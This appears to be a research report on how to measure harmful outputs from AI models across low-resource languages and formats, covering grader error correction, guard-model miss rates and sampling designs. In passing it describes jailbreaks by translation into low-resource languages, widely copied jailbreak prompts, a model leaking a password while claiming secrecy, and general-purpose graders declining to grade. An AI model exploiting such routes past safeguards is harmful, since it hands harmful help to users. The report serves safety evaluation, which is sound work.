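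In a conversation, a model that has given a little help with a harmful aim may also become more likely to give further help, because its earlier answer stays in the text it reads before each reply. Salmani and Lewis found some evidence for this. As their conversations continued, the grader marked more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the model's answers became less safe. However, the grader may have missed harmful aims that were worded indirectly. Testers could check whether earlier answers have this effect by replacing the unsafe ones with refusals and seeing whether the model's next answer is safer.

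## Can harmful outputs be counted reliably in these inputs?

Harmful outputs cannot yet be counted reliably for these inputs, at least not with a model grader whose errors nobody has measured. Such graders miss a larger share of harmful answers in some languages than in others, and when harm is rare, most of the answers they flag may be harmless. Testers can correct for both errors if people label enough answers in each language, but few studies have done this for low-resource languages.

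### The two errors of a grader

A grader can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the fraction of harmful answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless answers it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the rate that testers then observe:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

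In the earlier example with 10 million messages, the true rate of harmful answers was 0.05% for common inputs and 1% for the unusual group. Suppose, using invented figures, that the grader catches 80% of harmful answers to common inputs but only 50% in the unusual group, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers in both.

| Share of all messages | Common inputs | Unusual group |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 0.05% | 1.00% |
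| Harmful and flagged | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| Harmless but flagged | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Observed rate | 0.14% | 0.60% |

The unusual group is 20 times as risky as the common inputs but looks only 4.3 times as risky. About 71% of the flags on common inputs are false, compared with 17% of those in the unusual group. Over all 10 million messages, the developer would count about 14,900 harmful outputs when the true number is 6,900, and would attribute 8% of them to the unusual group instead of 29%.

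False alarms distort the ratio more than misses do. Without false alarms, the ratio would be 12.5. If the grader instead caught 80% of harmful answers in both groups but its false alarms stayed the same, the ratio would be 6.4.

The same grader would do better on a benchmark of harmful requests, where harmful answers are more common. If the true failure rates were 1% and 20%, the measured rates would be 0.9% and 10.1%, a ratio of about 11 instead of 20. A grader that is good enough for a benchmark can therefore still be poor at measuring harmful outputs in traffic.

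Grading errors also affect the production rate of 0.08% that Hu and colleagues measured with an automatic grader. The grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.08% of harmless answers, because it flagged only 0.08% of all answers. But the true rate could be far lower if most of those flags were wrong, or about 0.16% if they were all right and the grader missed half of the harmful answers.

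### Correcting the count

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the unusual group, this is (0.60% − 0.10%) / (50% − 0.10%), or 1%. In practice nobody knows the two error rates in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled, and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate.

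For common inputs, that interval can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the grader flagged 10 of 10,000 answers that people had labelled harmless. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At the low end, the corrected rate of harm is 0.11%, and at the high end it is below zero. The same uncertainty matters much less in the unusual group, where the corrected rate would be between 0.84% and 1.10%. There, the estimate depends more on how many harmful answers the grader misses. If it caught 50 of 100 answers labelled harmful, its sensitivity could be 40% to 60% and the corrected rate 0.83% to 1.25%.

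For common inputs, having people read a random sample of the flagged answers takes less work. If they find that 29% are harmful, about 0.04% of all messages led to harmful answers that the grader flagged. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 80% gives 0.05% for all harmful answers. This method doesn't require a separate estimate of the false-alarm rate, but privacy rules may stop staff from reading the messages.

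A calibration may also be wrong in a new setting. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration for a different model assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both models' answers. Reusing an English calibration for Swahili similarly assumes that the grader makes the same errors in both languages. In the example, a developer that assumed a sensitivity of 80% everywhere would estimate the unusual group's rate at 0.62% instead of 1%.

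The correction also becomes unstable when the grader barely distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. If it flags 50% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

### The joint test in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares a model grader with human graders in the joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The institute and government bodies from eight other places, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts per language about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers.

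| Language | Verdicts on which grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Japanese had the most disagreement and Swahili was among the languages with the least, so disagreement did not simply follow resource level. But the ranking is weak evidence about the grader. The Cantonese and Farsi sets had no attempts to override instructions, the type of prompt that caused the most disagreement in the non-English sets that included it. Most languages had few annotators, and annotators could see the grader's verdict, which may have influenced their own. The French team also reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, so the 8.3% disagreement rate in the table may also count disputes over whether an answer was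 a refusal.

The Japanese team published more detail for 400 answers from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the grader flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The grader missed 19 of the second model's 30 unacceptable answers and still agreed with people 95% of the time, because most answers were acceptable and easy to agree on. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a grader can count rare harm. The misses also distorted the comparison between models. The first model gave 2.7 times as many unacceptable answers as the second by the human count, but 3.7 times as many by the grader's count.

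It is encouraging that none of the 689 acceptable answers caused a false alarm, but with so few answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%. That is four times the rate that caused most of the distortion in the invented example.

Graders made mistakes most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One model, asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertisement without the spokesperson's permission, gave step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics, and the grader accepted the answer because of that section. In a French test, a model said it could not reveal a password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. The grader recorded that the model had kept the secret. In Farsi, the grader often missed refusals that came later in an answer.

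The results for some languages partly measure how the grader handles English answers. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the grader might make different errors with a newer model that answers in Telugu.

Human graders also make mistakes. The four Korean reviewers disagreed considerably on some answers, and reviewers sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. A correction based on one person's labels will include that person's mistakes.

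In other comparisons, automated graders seem to agree somewhat better with people. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had one native speaker per language grade 400 answers on a five-point scale without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4o gave the same score in 85% of cases in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. For models that accept images, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% across ten languages. These agreement rates don't show what share of harmful answers the grader missed.

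Such checks are rare outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of language technology papers and found 650 that mention model graders. Only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and the survey found that researchers tended to trust the graders too much.

### Moderation models

A moderation model, or guard model, is a classifier trained to flag harmful messages or answers. Developers use these models to block content, and researchers use them as cheap graders. Sabadin and colleagues tested two families of multilingual guard models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, on hate speech in eleven languages. The hateful examples contained no slurs or explicit insults. The harmless examples resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives results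 for five of the languages and for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, hateful missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
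| Hindi (romanised) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also had their lowest false-alarm rate there, so a report that gave only false alarms would make Hindi speakers look the best served. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other tests, where several guard models seem precise outside English because they flag too little.

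In Arabic and romanised Hindi, even a larger model was little better than guessing at telling hateful examples from harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues measured the chance that a model scores a hateful example above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. In the nine other languages, the average rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure, so the examples were readable to people.

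Such uneven miss rates could hide most of a group's extra risk. If the larger Qwen3Guard missed harmful answers at the same rates as it missed hate, it would catch 91% in English and 23% in romanised Hindi. If harmful answers were actually 20 times as common in romanised Hindi as in English, they would then appear only about 5 times as common, even with no false alarms.

The exact rates probably don't apply to ordinary chatbot answers. These models are intended to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, but Sabadin and colleagues used them for a different task. The hateful examples came from only about 20 templates per language, and none of the languages is low-resource by the paper's own definition. All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour.

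*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests how well a guard model judges model answers in 17 languages. Of the 29,053 answers, 16.6% were unsafe. The guard model missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Its developers had used failures on this benchmark to create training data, so it may do worse on other data.

Across all languages, it missed 360 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones, about 6% of all harmless answers. At that false-alarm rate, more than 99% of its flags would be false in traffic where 0.05% of answers are harmful. Ordinary messages are probably easier to judge than those in a safety benchmark, but the false-alarm rate would have to be far lower for the raw count of flags to be usable.

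General-purpose models may be better graders for African languages than specialised guard models. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well both kinds of model recognise harmful requests in ten African languages, and leading general-purpose models did better. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless requests.

A general-purpose model may refuse to grade some answers. When Azime and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge answers to harmful prompts, it gave no verdict for 5% in English and 36% in the African languages. Claude Fable 5 gave no verdict for 63% in English and 71% in the African languages, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged nearly all of the answers. If the ungraded answers are mostly harmful and testers drop them, the tested model will look safer than it is, especially in the African languages.

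### Answers that are neither safe nor useful

A model may answer a harmful request with text that is off-topic, garbled or too vague to act on. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests in a language it handles badly. It refuses 300, gives usable harmful help on 100 and answers the other 600 with unusable text.

| Treatment of unusable answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70% |
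| Leave them out | 25% |
| Count them as safe | 10% |

Published studies use all three rules. Ifebi and colleagues counted every non-refusal as a failure, Shen and colleagues left irrelevant answers out, and Deng and colleagues kept invalid answers in the total without counting them as unsafe. Counting every non-refusal inflates failure rates in languages the model handles poorly, because it includes incoherent answers that are useless for causing harm.

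Nawal and colleagues tested four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, by having them read a web page that supported a harmful request and then answer. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% on average in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, but refusals stayed at about 25%. The share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make the models look safer in these languages, while counting every non-refusal as harmful would show almost no difference from English.

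In every language, most of the non-harmful answers from the leading closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested were genuine refusals. Another model sorted the answers, though, and no human checked its labels. The result fits the check by Zhang and colleagues, which found little incomprehension in Grok's safe answers. Azime and colleagues also found a large difference between weak and strong models. For language quality in the African languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2.

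Unusable answers can still be dangerous when the question is innocent. Suppose a pregnant woman asks in Telugu whether a medicine is safe, and the model confuses its name with that of another medicine. If the answer is readable, it could harm her baby. The Canadian team that handled Telugu in the joint test had one annotator, who marked many irrelevant answers as harmless. The team asked whether such answers might be more dangerous in real use. The test did not measure how often people act on them.

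Whether a poor answer should count as harmful depends on the request. Garbled instructions for a crime give the user no real help and should not count. A wrong answer to a medical question should count if it could hurt someone who believed it. Discarding all poor answers would leave out of the estimate some of the harm that innocent users face in the languages where a model performs worst.

### What a sound protocol needs

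Native speakers should label a sample of answers in each language without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model. At least two people should read each answer, and medical answers also need someone with medical knowledge. The country the annotators come from may matter too. The Cantonese annotator in the joint test judged answers under Canadian law, which made some of the copyright prompts pointless because the works were no longer protected there.

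The labels should separate refusals, harmful answers, harmless help and answers that show the model didn't understand the input. The joint test added a "not applicable" label for unusual cases, and Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for off-topic, garbled and mixed-language answers. Testers should also report how many answers the grader refused to judge.

They should then publish the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately for each language, with the number of answers used to calculate each rate. Small samples can make languages appear to differ when they don't. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has the same true error rate of 10% in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each will show, on average, a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst language. About 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error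 rate 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Comparing sensitivity requires this many harmful answers in each language, which are hard to collect from traffic where harm is rare.

If a developer can't find native speakers, it can grade each answer twice, once in the original language and once in English translation. Nawal and colleagues did this with 163 answers in Igbo. GPT-4o judged 46.6% harmful in Igbo and 57.1% in translation, and its verdict changed for 45 answers. In Haitian Creole, its verdict changed for only 4 of 76 answers. This check can reveal an unreliable grader, but it can't show which verdict is right, because the grader may have misread the Igbo, or the translation may have changed the meaning.

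## Do these inputs in fact produce a large share of harmful outputs?

Low-resource languages probably account for a small share of harmful outputs, though with many models that share is larger than the languages' share of traffic. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, because no major developer appears to publish figures on harmful outputs by language or format. Any estimate has to combine old public chat logs, a few findings from developers and ratios from benchmarks. Images and long conversations might account for a larger share, because they are probably more common.

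### Harm in public chat logs

Public logs of real chats come closest to direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.18% of the chatbots' turns in WildChat and 4.12% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues found 3.2% in ShareChat. These rates are 40 to 65 times the 0.08% that Hu and colleagues measured in production.

Much of that difference probably comes from what the tool flags. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the flagged user turns in WildChat, and many explicit stories harm nobody. A toxicity tool can also miss a polite answer that explains how to make a poison. WildChat's models were also old, and toxic answers became much rarer after OpenAI updated the models in June 2023.

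*An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* (Creo, 2024) breaks down moderation scores by language, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in 28 European languages. The moderation tool gives each message a score from 0 to 1 in each category. Creo took the highest score for each message and averaged these within each language.

| Language | Average score, user messages | Average score, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
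| English | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Catalan | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ukrainian | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Maltese | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Irish | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Chatbots appeared to give far fewer toxic answers in Irish and Maltese, which have very little text on the web, than in English. But the logs contain so few messages in these two languages that their user scores showed no statistically significant difference from those of any other language. The logs contain many more messages in Ukrainian, and its user scores did differ significantly from those for English.

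Some of the gap between Ukrainian and English may come from the moderation tool. One guard model caught 91% of hateful examples in English and 23% in romanised Hindi. If OpenAI's tool were equally uneven between English and Ukrainian, that would explain a fourfold difference in scores, but the answers' scores differ by a factor of 15. Ukrainian speakers probably also made fewer toxic requests. Yan and colleagues found that more toxic users received more toxic answers on every platform they measured, so a language with fewer toxic requests should have fewer toxic answers.

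These logs are weak evidence against the claim that smaller languages account for a large share of harmful outputs, because they mostly measure sexual content and Creo's comparison includes no African or Asian languages.

### What developers have found in real conversations

Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations with Claude by topic, so that staff can study how people use the model without reading the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used the tool to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two mostly agreed, but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content.

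This shows that a safeguard in a real product had a weakness involving translation. It does not show how many harmful answers users received, since Claude may have refused requests that the classifiers missed. Tamkin and colleagues also found that economics, care for the elderly, and anime and manga were more common topics in languages other than English. They do not report a rate of harmful outputs for any language.

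Such a breakdown would be cheap to produce. Clio already records each conversation's language, and Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Clio is less useful for very rare languages because it finds only patterns that occur in many conversations.

OpenAI has published more about harm in its traffic. Williams and colleagues give the rates of several kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT's answers, broken down by type of harm rather than by language. For GPT-5.4, the rates for nine kinds, from sexual content to extremism, add up to 274 per 100,000 answers, or 0.27%. (The true total is lower if some answers belong to more than one kind.)

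These rates come from about 700,000 answers. A language with 1% of that traffic would have about 7,000 answers. At the average rate, about 19 of them would be harmful, which is enough for a rough estimate. A language with 0.01% of the traffic would have about 70 answers, probably none of them harmful.

European law will not fill this gap soon. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company organises its data by type of violation, detection method and restriction. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that the required format does not always suit a service like Claude.

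Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* reproduces, requires very large online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. But the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine rather than a platform in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) asks only platforms for accuracy by language. Even if the rule covered ChatGPT, the figures would describe its moderation rather than its harmful answers, and would leave out Swahili and Hindi, which are not official EU languages.

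Outsiders can still test a finished product, including its filters. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot blocked 93% of prompts about EU elections in English but only 23% in Greek. For US elections, the lowest blocking rate was 20%, in German. German is well represented on the web, so a lack of web text cannot fully explain the differences. These rates do not measure harm, because an unblocked answer about an election may be accurate.

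### Benchmark ratios in the share-of-harm formula

Without a breakdown of real traffic, the best available test is to put benchmark ratios into the share-of-harm formula. The table does this for traffic shares of 2% and 10%. The last column gives the traffic share at which the group would cause half of all harm.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | Share of harm at 2% of traffic | Share of harm at 10% of traffic | Traffic share needed for half |
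|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Bengali against English | 0.56 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 64% |
| Four closed models with a web page, lower-resource languages against English | 2.4 | 4.7% | 21% | 29% |
| Models from 2023, low- against high-resource languages | 3 | 5.8% | 25% | 25% |
| Three small open models, low- against high-resource languages | 4.6 | 8.6% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-4 in 2023, any of several low-resource languages against English | 79 | 62% | 90% | 1.3% |

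If these inputs make up 2% of traffic, these ratios, apart from the ratio of 79, imply that they produce between about 1% and 9% of harmful outputs. For Grok, their share of harmful outputs would be smaller than their share of traffic.

The 79% figure is for attackers who try several languages, so it does not apply to ordinary traffic. Later work often leaves out that condition. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), for example, says that translation into low-resource languages gets past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time.

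Aziz and colleagues found that three models failed to refuse 56.1% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and 12.1% in high-resource ones, a ratio of 4.6. The ratio was fairly similar across the models, from 4.1 for Llama to 5.4 for Gemma. But the failures include garbled answers, so the ratio for usable harmful answers is probably lower.

Nawal and colleagues sent models harmful requests with the address of a web page that supported them. The four closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer for about 18% of the requests in English. The average for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole was about 43%, or 2.4 times the English rate. Few people send requests like these, so the ratio may not apply to ordinary chats.

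The ratio of failure rates in other languages to those in English also becomes very uncertain when the model almost never fails in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, for example, the small Llama model failed on 9.3% of prompts in other languages but on none of 75 in English. If its true English rate were 3.9%, the highest reasonably consistent with that result, the ratio would be 2.4, and other languages with 2% of traffic would produce about 5% of harmful outputs. If the English rate were 0.1%, the ratio would be 93 and their share would be about 66%. A developer would need to test thousands of English prompts to tell these cases apart.

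All the figures in the table assume that people make harmful requests equally often in both groups and that innocent requests never lead to harm. The first assumption looks doubtful, because in Creo's data the average score for Spanish user messages was 40% of the score for English ones. If speakers of low-resource languages also made harmful requests 40% as often, the ratio of 3 would fall to 1.2 and the group's share of harm from 5.8% to 2.4%. The ratio of 4.6 would fall to 1.8, and the share from 8.6% to 3.6%.

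### A check against total harm

At OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.4, 100,000 messages would produce 274 harmful outputs. A group with 2% of traffic would send 2,000 of those messages. For the group to account for half of the harmful outputs, 137 of its messages, or 6.9%, would have to get a harmful answer.

If all the harm came from harmful requests and the model complied with every one, those requests would have to make up 6.9% of the group's messages. If it complied with one in five, they would have to make up more than a third. That is hard to believe of Swahili speakers in general, though it could be true of a format used mainly by attackers. The group would cause 6% of the harm if only about 0.8% of its messages received harmful answers.

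At Hu and colleagues' lower production rate of 0.08%, the group would cause half the harm if 2% of its messages received harmful answers. If the model gave harmful answers to one in five harmful requests, 10% of the group's messages would have to be harmful requests. This is less extreme but still seems unlikely for a whole language.

### Reasons to expect a large share

If a model almost never fails on common inputs, rare inputs could account for most of the remaining harm. With the system prompt for Anthropic's chat website, Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests across seven widely used languages. If it failed on 23% of harmful requests in untested languages, and those languages made up 2% of traffic, they would account for half the harm.

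There is no published evidence of a gap that large in Fable 5.1, and results from other models suggest that improvements in English usually help elsewhere too. After English-only safety training, the larger model in the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues had a ratio of nearly 8. At that ratio, inputs that make up 2% of traffic would produce 13% of the harm. Qwen3.5 almost never failed in English or after translation. A very low failure rate in English therefore makes it possible for these inputs to produce a large share of the harm, but doesn't make it likely.

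Growth in low-resource markets will slowly raise these languages' share of harmful outputs. If a group's traffic produces harmful outputs at 4.6 times the rate of other traffic, doubling the group from 2% to 4% of all traffic raises its share of harm from about 9% to 16%. It would need 18% of traffic to account for half the harm. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, the fastest-growing languages in OpenAI's statistics, would probably still be far below 18% if their shares of traffic doubled again.

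Deliberate misuse could change these inputs' share of harmful outputs faster, because a few people can send many harmful requests. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven jailbreak prompts that were circulating online. If each use was one turn, these made up about 0.4% of turns but 3% of the toxic answers, a risk ratio of about 8. At most 1,300 of the roughly 205,000 users sent them.

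Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude, which is good evidence that people copy methods that work. If a language or an encoding became known as the easiest way past a safeguard, many people might switch to it. In a language with little traffic, one organised group could produce most of the harmful outputs. But attackers can also use jailbreaks in English, so they have little reason to switch while those still work.

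Harm from innocent questions is the hardest part to estimate and could be the largest. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models in ten languages and found that the models struggled most with requests that sound harmless but could lead to physical injury, such as asking which cleaning products to mix for a stubborn stain. ChatGPT's performance on such requests differed greatly between English and other languages.

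Judging by OpenAI's figures, wrong answers are common enough to matter. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 268 of every 100,000 answers, compared with 225 for the nine kinds of disallowed content combined. Most fabricated facts are probably harmless, such as a wrong date in an essay. But if even a tenth were dangerous, and they were several times as common in languages the model handles poorly, the ratios from refusal tests would be too low. Nobody has published how often this happens in real traffic in any low-resource language.

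Common formats could produce a large share of harmful outputs with a much smaller increase in the rate of harmful answers than rare formats would need. Conversations with more than ten turns contained at least 15% of all turns in WildChat. If answers in those conversations were three times as likely to be harmful as other answers (an invented ratio), they would make up about 35% of harmful answers.

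### Reasons to expect a small share

Most harmful requests come in common languages simply because most messages do. Harmful requests could still make up a larger share of messages in other languages, so this argument is good only if they do not. Creo's scores suggest that the share is lower in several smaller European languages. But people who seek sexual content may differ from people who seek help with fraud or violence, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of harm.

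Another argument is that some tests count garbled answers as unsafe, although such answers give a criminal little help. Azime and colleagues, for example, tell their grader to do this, so their results would overstate how much usable help a model gives with harmful tasks.

The argument that poor answers reduce harm works better for weak models than for strong ones. Once they had fetched the web page, the small models tested by Nawal and colleagues gave harmful answers less often in lower-resource languages than in English, but they also fetched the page for more of the requests. Overall, they gave harmful answers to about 39% of requests in English and 48% in lower-resource languages. The closed models were less safe at both steps in lower-resource languages. Since most people use the strong models, poor answers probably reduce the share of harm less than tests of small models suggest.

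Small or reversed gaps in newer models, such as the one Zhang and colleagues found in Grok, are better evidence that these inputs don't produce a large share of harmful outputs. But GPT models often showed the opposite pattern in the same study, so Grok's results are weak evidence about ChatGPT. A low ratio for one model also doesn't show how it handles code-switching or images, or how a later version would behave.

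### Number, severity and risk to each user

A group's share of harmful outputs does not measure how bad those outputs are. Across nine kinds of disallowed output from GPT-5.4, sexual content made up 40% of the total and self-harm a little over 1%. If a developer simply adds up these outputs, the total will mostly reflect explicit text and harassment.

A small group can therefore cause much of a serious harm without much effect on the total. At 3.7 cases per 100,000 answers, a group with 2% of traffic would account for half of the self-harm outputs if just under one in a thousand of its messages led to one. Those cases would make up less than 1% of harmful outputs across all nine kinds. The earlier argument that a 2% group is unlikely to cause half the total does not apply to a harm this rare.

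Traffic matters even less for the most severe misuse. A single answer that helped someone build a biological weapon could do more damage than every explicit story in WildChat, even if the attacker wrote in a language that almost no other user speaks. The relevant figure for this risk is how often a request succeeds in at least one of the languages or formats an attacker might try, such as the 79% for GPT-4.

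A language can account for little of the total harm even when its speakers face a higher risk than other users. If a language has 0.1% of traffic and three times the usual rate of harmful answers, it accounts for only 0.3% of the harm. But if the usual rate is 2.7 harmful answers per 1,000 messages, roughly the total for GPT-5.4, its speakers receive about 8 per 1,000. Dividing the traffic into smaller groups or adding more English speakers would shrink the language's share of harm without making its speakers any safer.

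Individual users differ widely even from that average, because many harmful answers go to users who asked for them. A woman who uses ChatGPT in Hausa for recipes and questions about her son's asthma may never make a harmful request. Her risk depends on how often the model gives dangerous answers to innocent questions in Hausa, which none of the ratios in the table measures.

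## How should tests be sampled and weighted to estimate total harm?

To estimate total harm, a tester should draw a separate random sample from each input group, take extra prompts from the risky groups, and weight each result by the number of real messages it represents. Even 10,000 prompts give only a rough total, because harmful answers are rare. A developer can also replay a random sample of real conversations with a new model. This weights every group in the sampled traffic correctly, but the sample contains few messages in any rare language or format.

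### Sampling each group separately

Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. The tester divides traffic into groups that don't overlap, draws a random sample from each, and adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ Nᵢ × (xᵢ / nᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of messages in group i, nᵢ is the number of prompts the tester draws from it, and xᵢ is the number of harmful answers to those prompts. Each prompt stands for Nᵢ / nᵢ real messages. The earlier example had 200,000 unusual messages and 9.8 million common ones. If the tester takes 5,000 prompts from each group, each harmful answer in the test counts as 40 harmful answers in the unusual group and 1,960 in the common one.

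The weights correct for the number of prompts from each group, but not for unrepresentative prompts within a group. For example, five thousand benchmark questions translated into Swahili are not a random sample of what Swahili speakers ask, however they are weighted.

### How to divide 10,000 prompts

The simplest choice is proportional sampling, where each group's share of the test equals its share of traffic. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described an allocation that makes the estimated total as precise as possible. Each group gets prompts in proportion to its traffic share times its standard deviation:

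nᵢ ∝ wᵢ × √(hᵢ × (1 − hᵢ))

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary within the group. It is zero if every answer is safe and largest if half are harmful. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies this formula to tests of AI models.

In the example, the harmful-output rate is 1% in the unusual group and 0.05% in the common one. The standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.0224, so the unusual group should get 0.02 × 0.0995 / (0.02 × 0.0995 + 0.98 × 0.0224), or 8.3%, of the prompts. The table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 prompts between the groups. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The true total is 6,900 harmful outputs.

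| Allocation | Prompts from the unusual group | Expected harmful answers, unusual | Expected harmful answers, common | Standard error of the unusual group's rate | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 200 | 2 | 4.9 | 0.70 points | 2,620 |
| Neyman | 833 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0.34 points | 2,390 |
| Equal halves | 5,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.14 points | 3,110 |

Neyman's allocation lowers the variance of the estimated total (the standard error squared) by only about a sixth compared with proportional sampling. Its main benefit is that it halves the standard error of the estimate for the unusual group. Splitting the sample equally between the two groups gives the best estimate for the unusual group but the worst estimate of the total, because it leaves too few prompts for the common inputs, which produce most of the harm.

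Even with the best allocation, the standard error is about a third of the total. Getting it down to a tenth would take about 120,000 prompts with Neyman's allocation and 144,000 with proportional sampling.

Dividing traffic by risk as well as by language helps much more. Suppose that 5% of messages in both groups are harmful requests, that innocent requests never lead to harm, and that the tester can tell the two kinds apart. If all 10,000 prompts come from the harmful requests, the standard error of the total falls from 2,390 to about 530. In practice, no classifier sorts requests perfectly, and some innocent questions do get dangerous answers, so the tester would still have to sample messages that look innocent, which would reduce the gain.

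Morikawa and colleagues show that when the cost per prompt differs between groups, each group's number of prompts should also be divided by the square root of that cost. If using native speakers makes grading four times as expensive in the unusual group, the best estimate of the total for the same budget uses about 380 unusual prompts instead of 833.

### Choosing the allocation before knowing the rates

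Neyman's formula needs the harmful-output rates, which the tester is trying to measure. Testers often estimate these rates from a small pilot, but this can allocate prompts badly when failures are rare. If the pilot finds no failures in a group, the group's estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets hardly any more prompts. Morikawa and colleagues simulated a test with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Relying on a small pilot gave 4 to 38 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, while sampling equally from each group gave at most 1.5 times.

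*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to add half a failure and half a success to each group's pilot results. Its pilots use ten prompts per group, which is too few for failure rates as low as those in the example. Nine times out of ten, neither group would have a failure, so both would get the same estimated standard deviation and the tester would return to proportional sampling. Results from an earlier version of the model would probably be a better guide.

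Another option is to use a smaller model as a stand-in for the one being tested. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that, on a general knowledge test, this lowered the squared error to about 84% of the error from simple random sampling, compared with 91% for proportional allocation. The gain is modest, as in the example.

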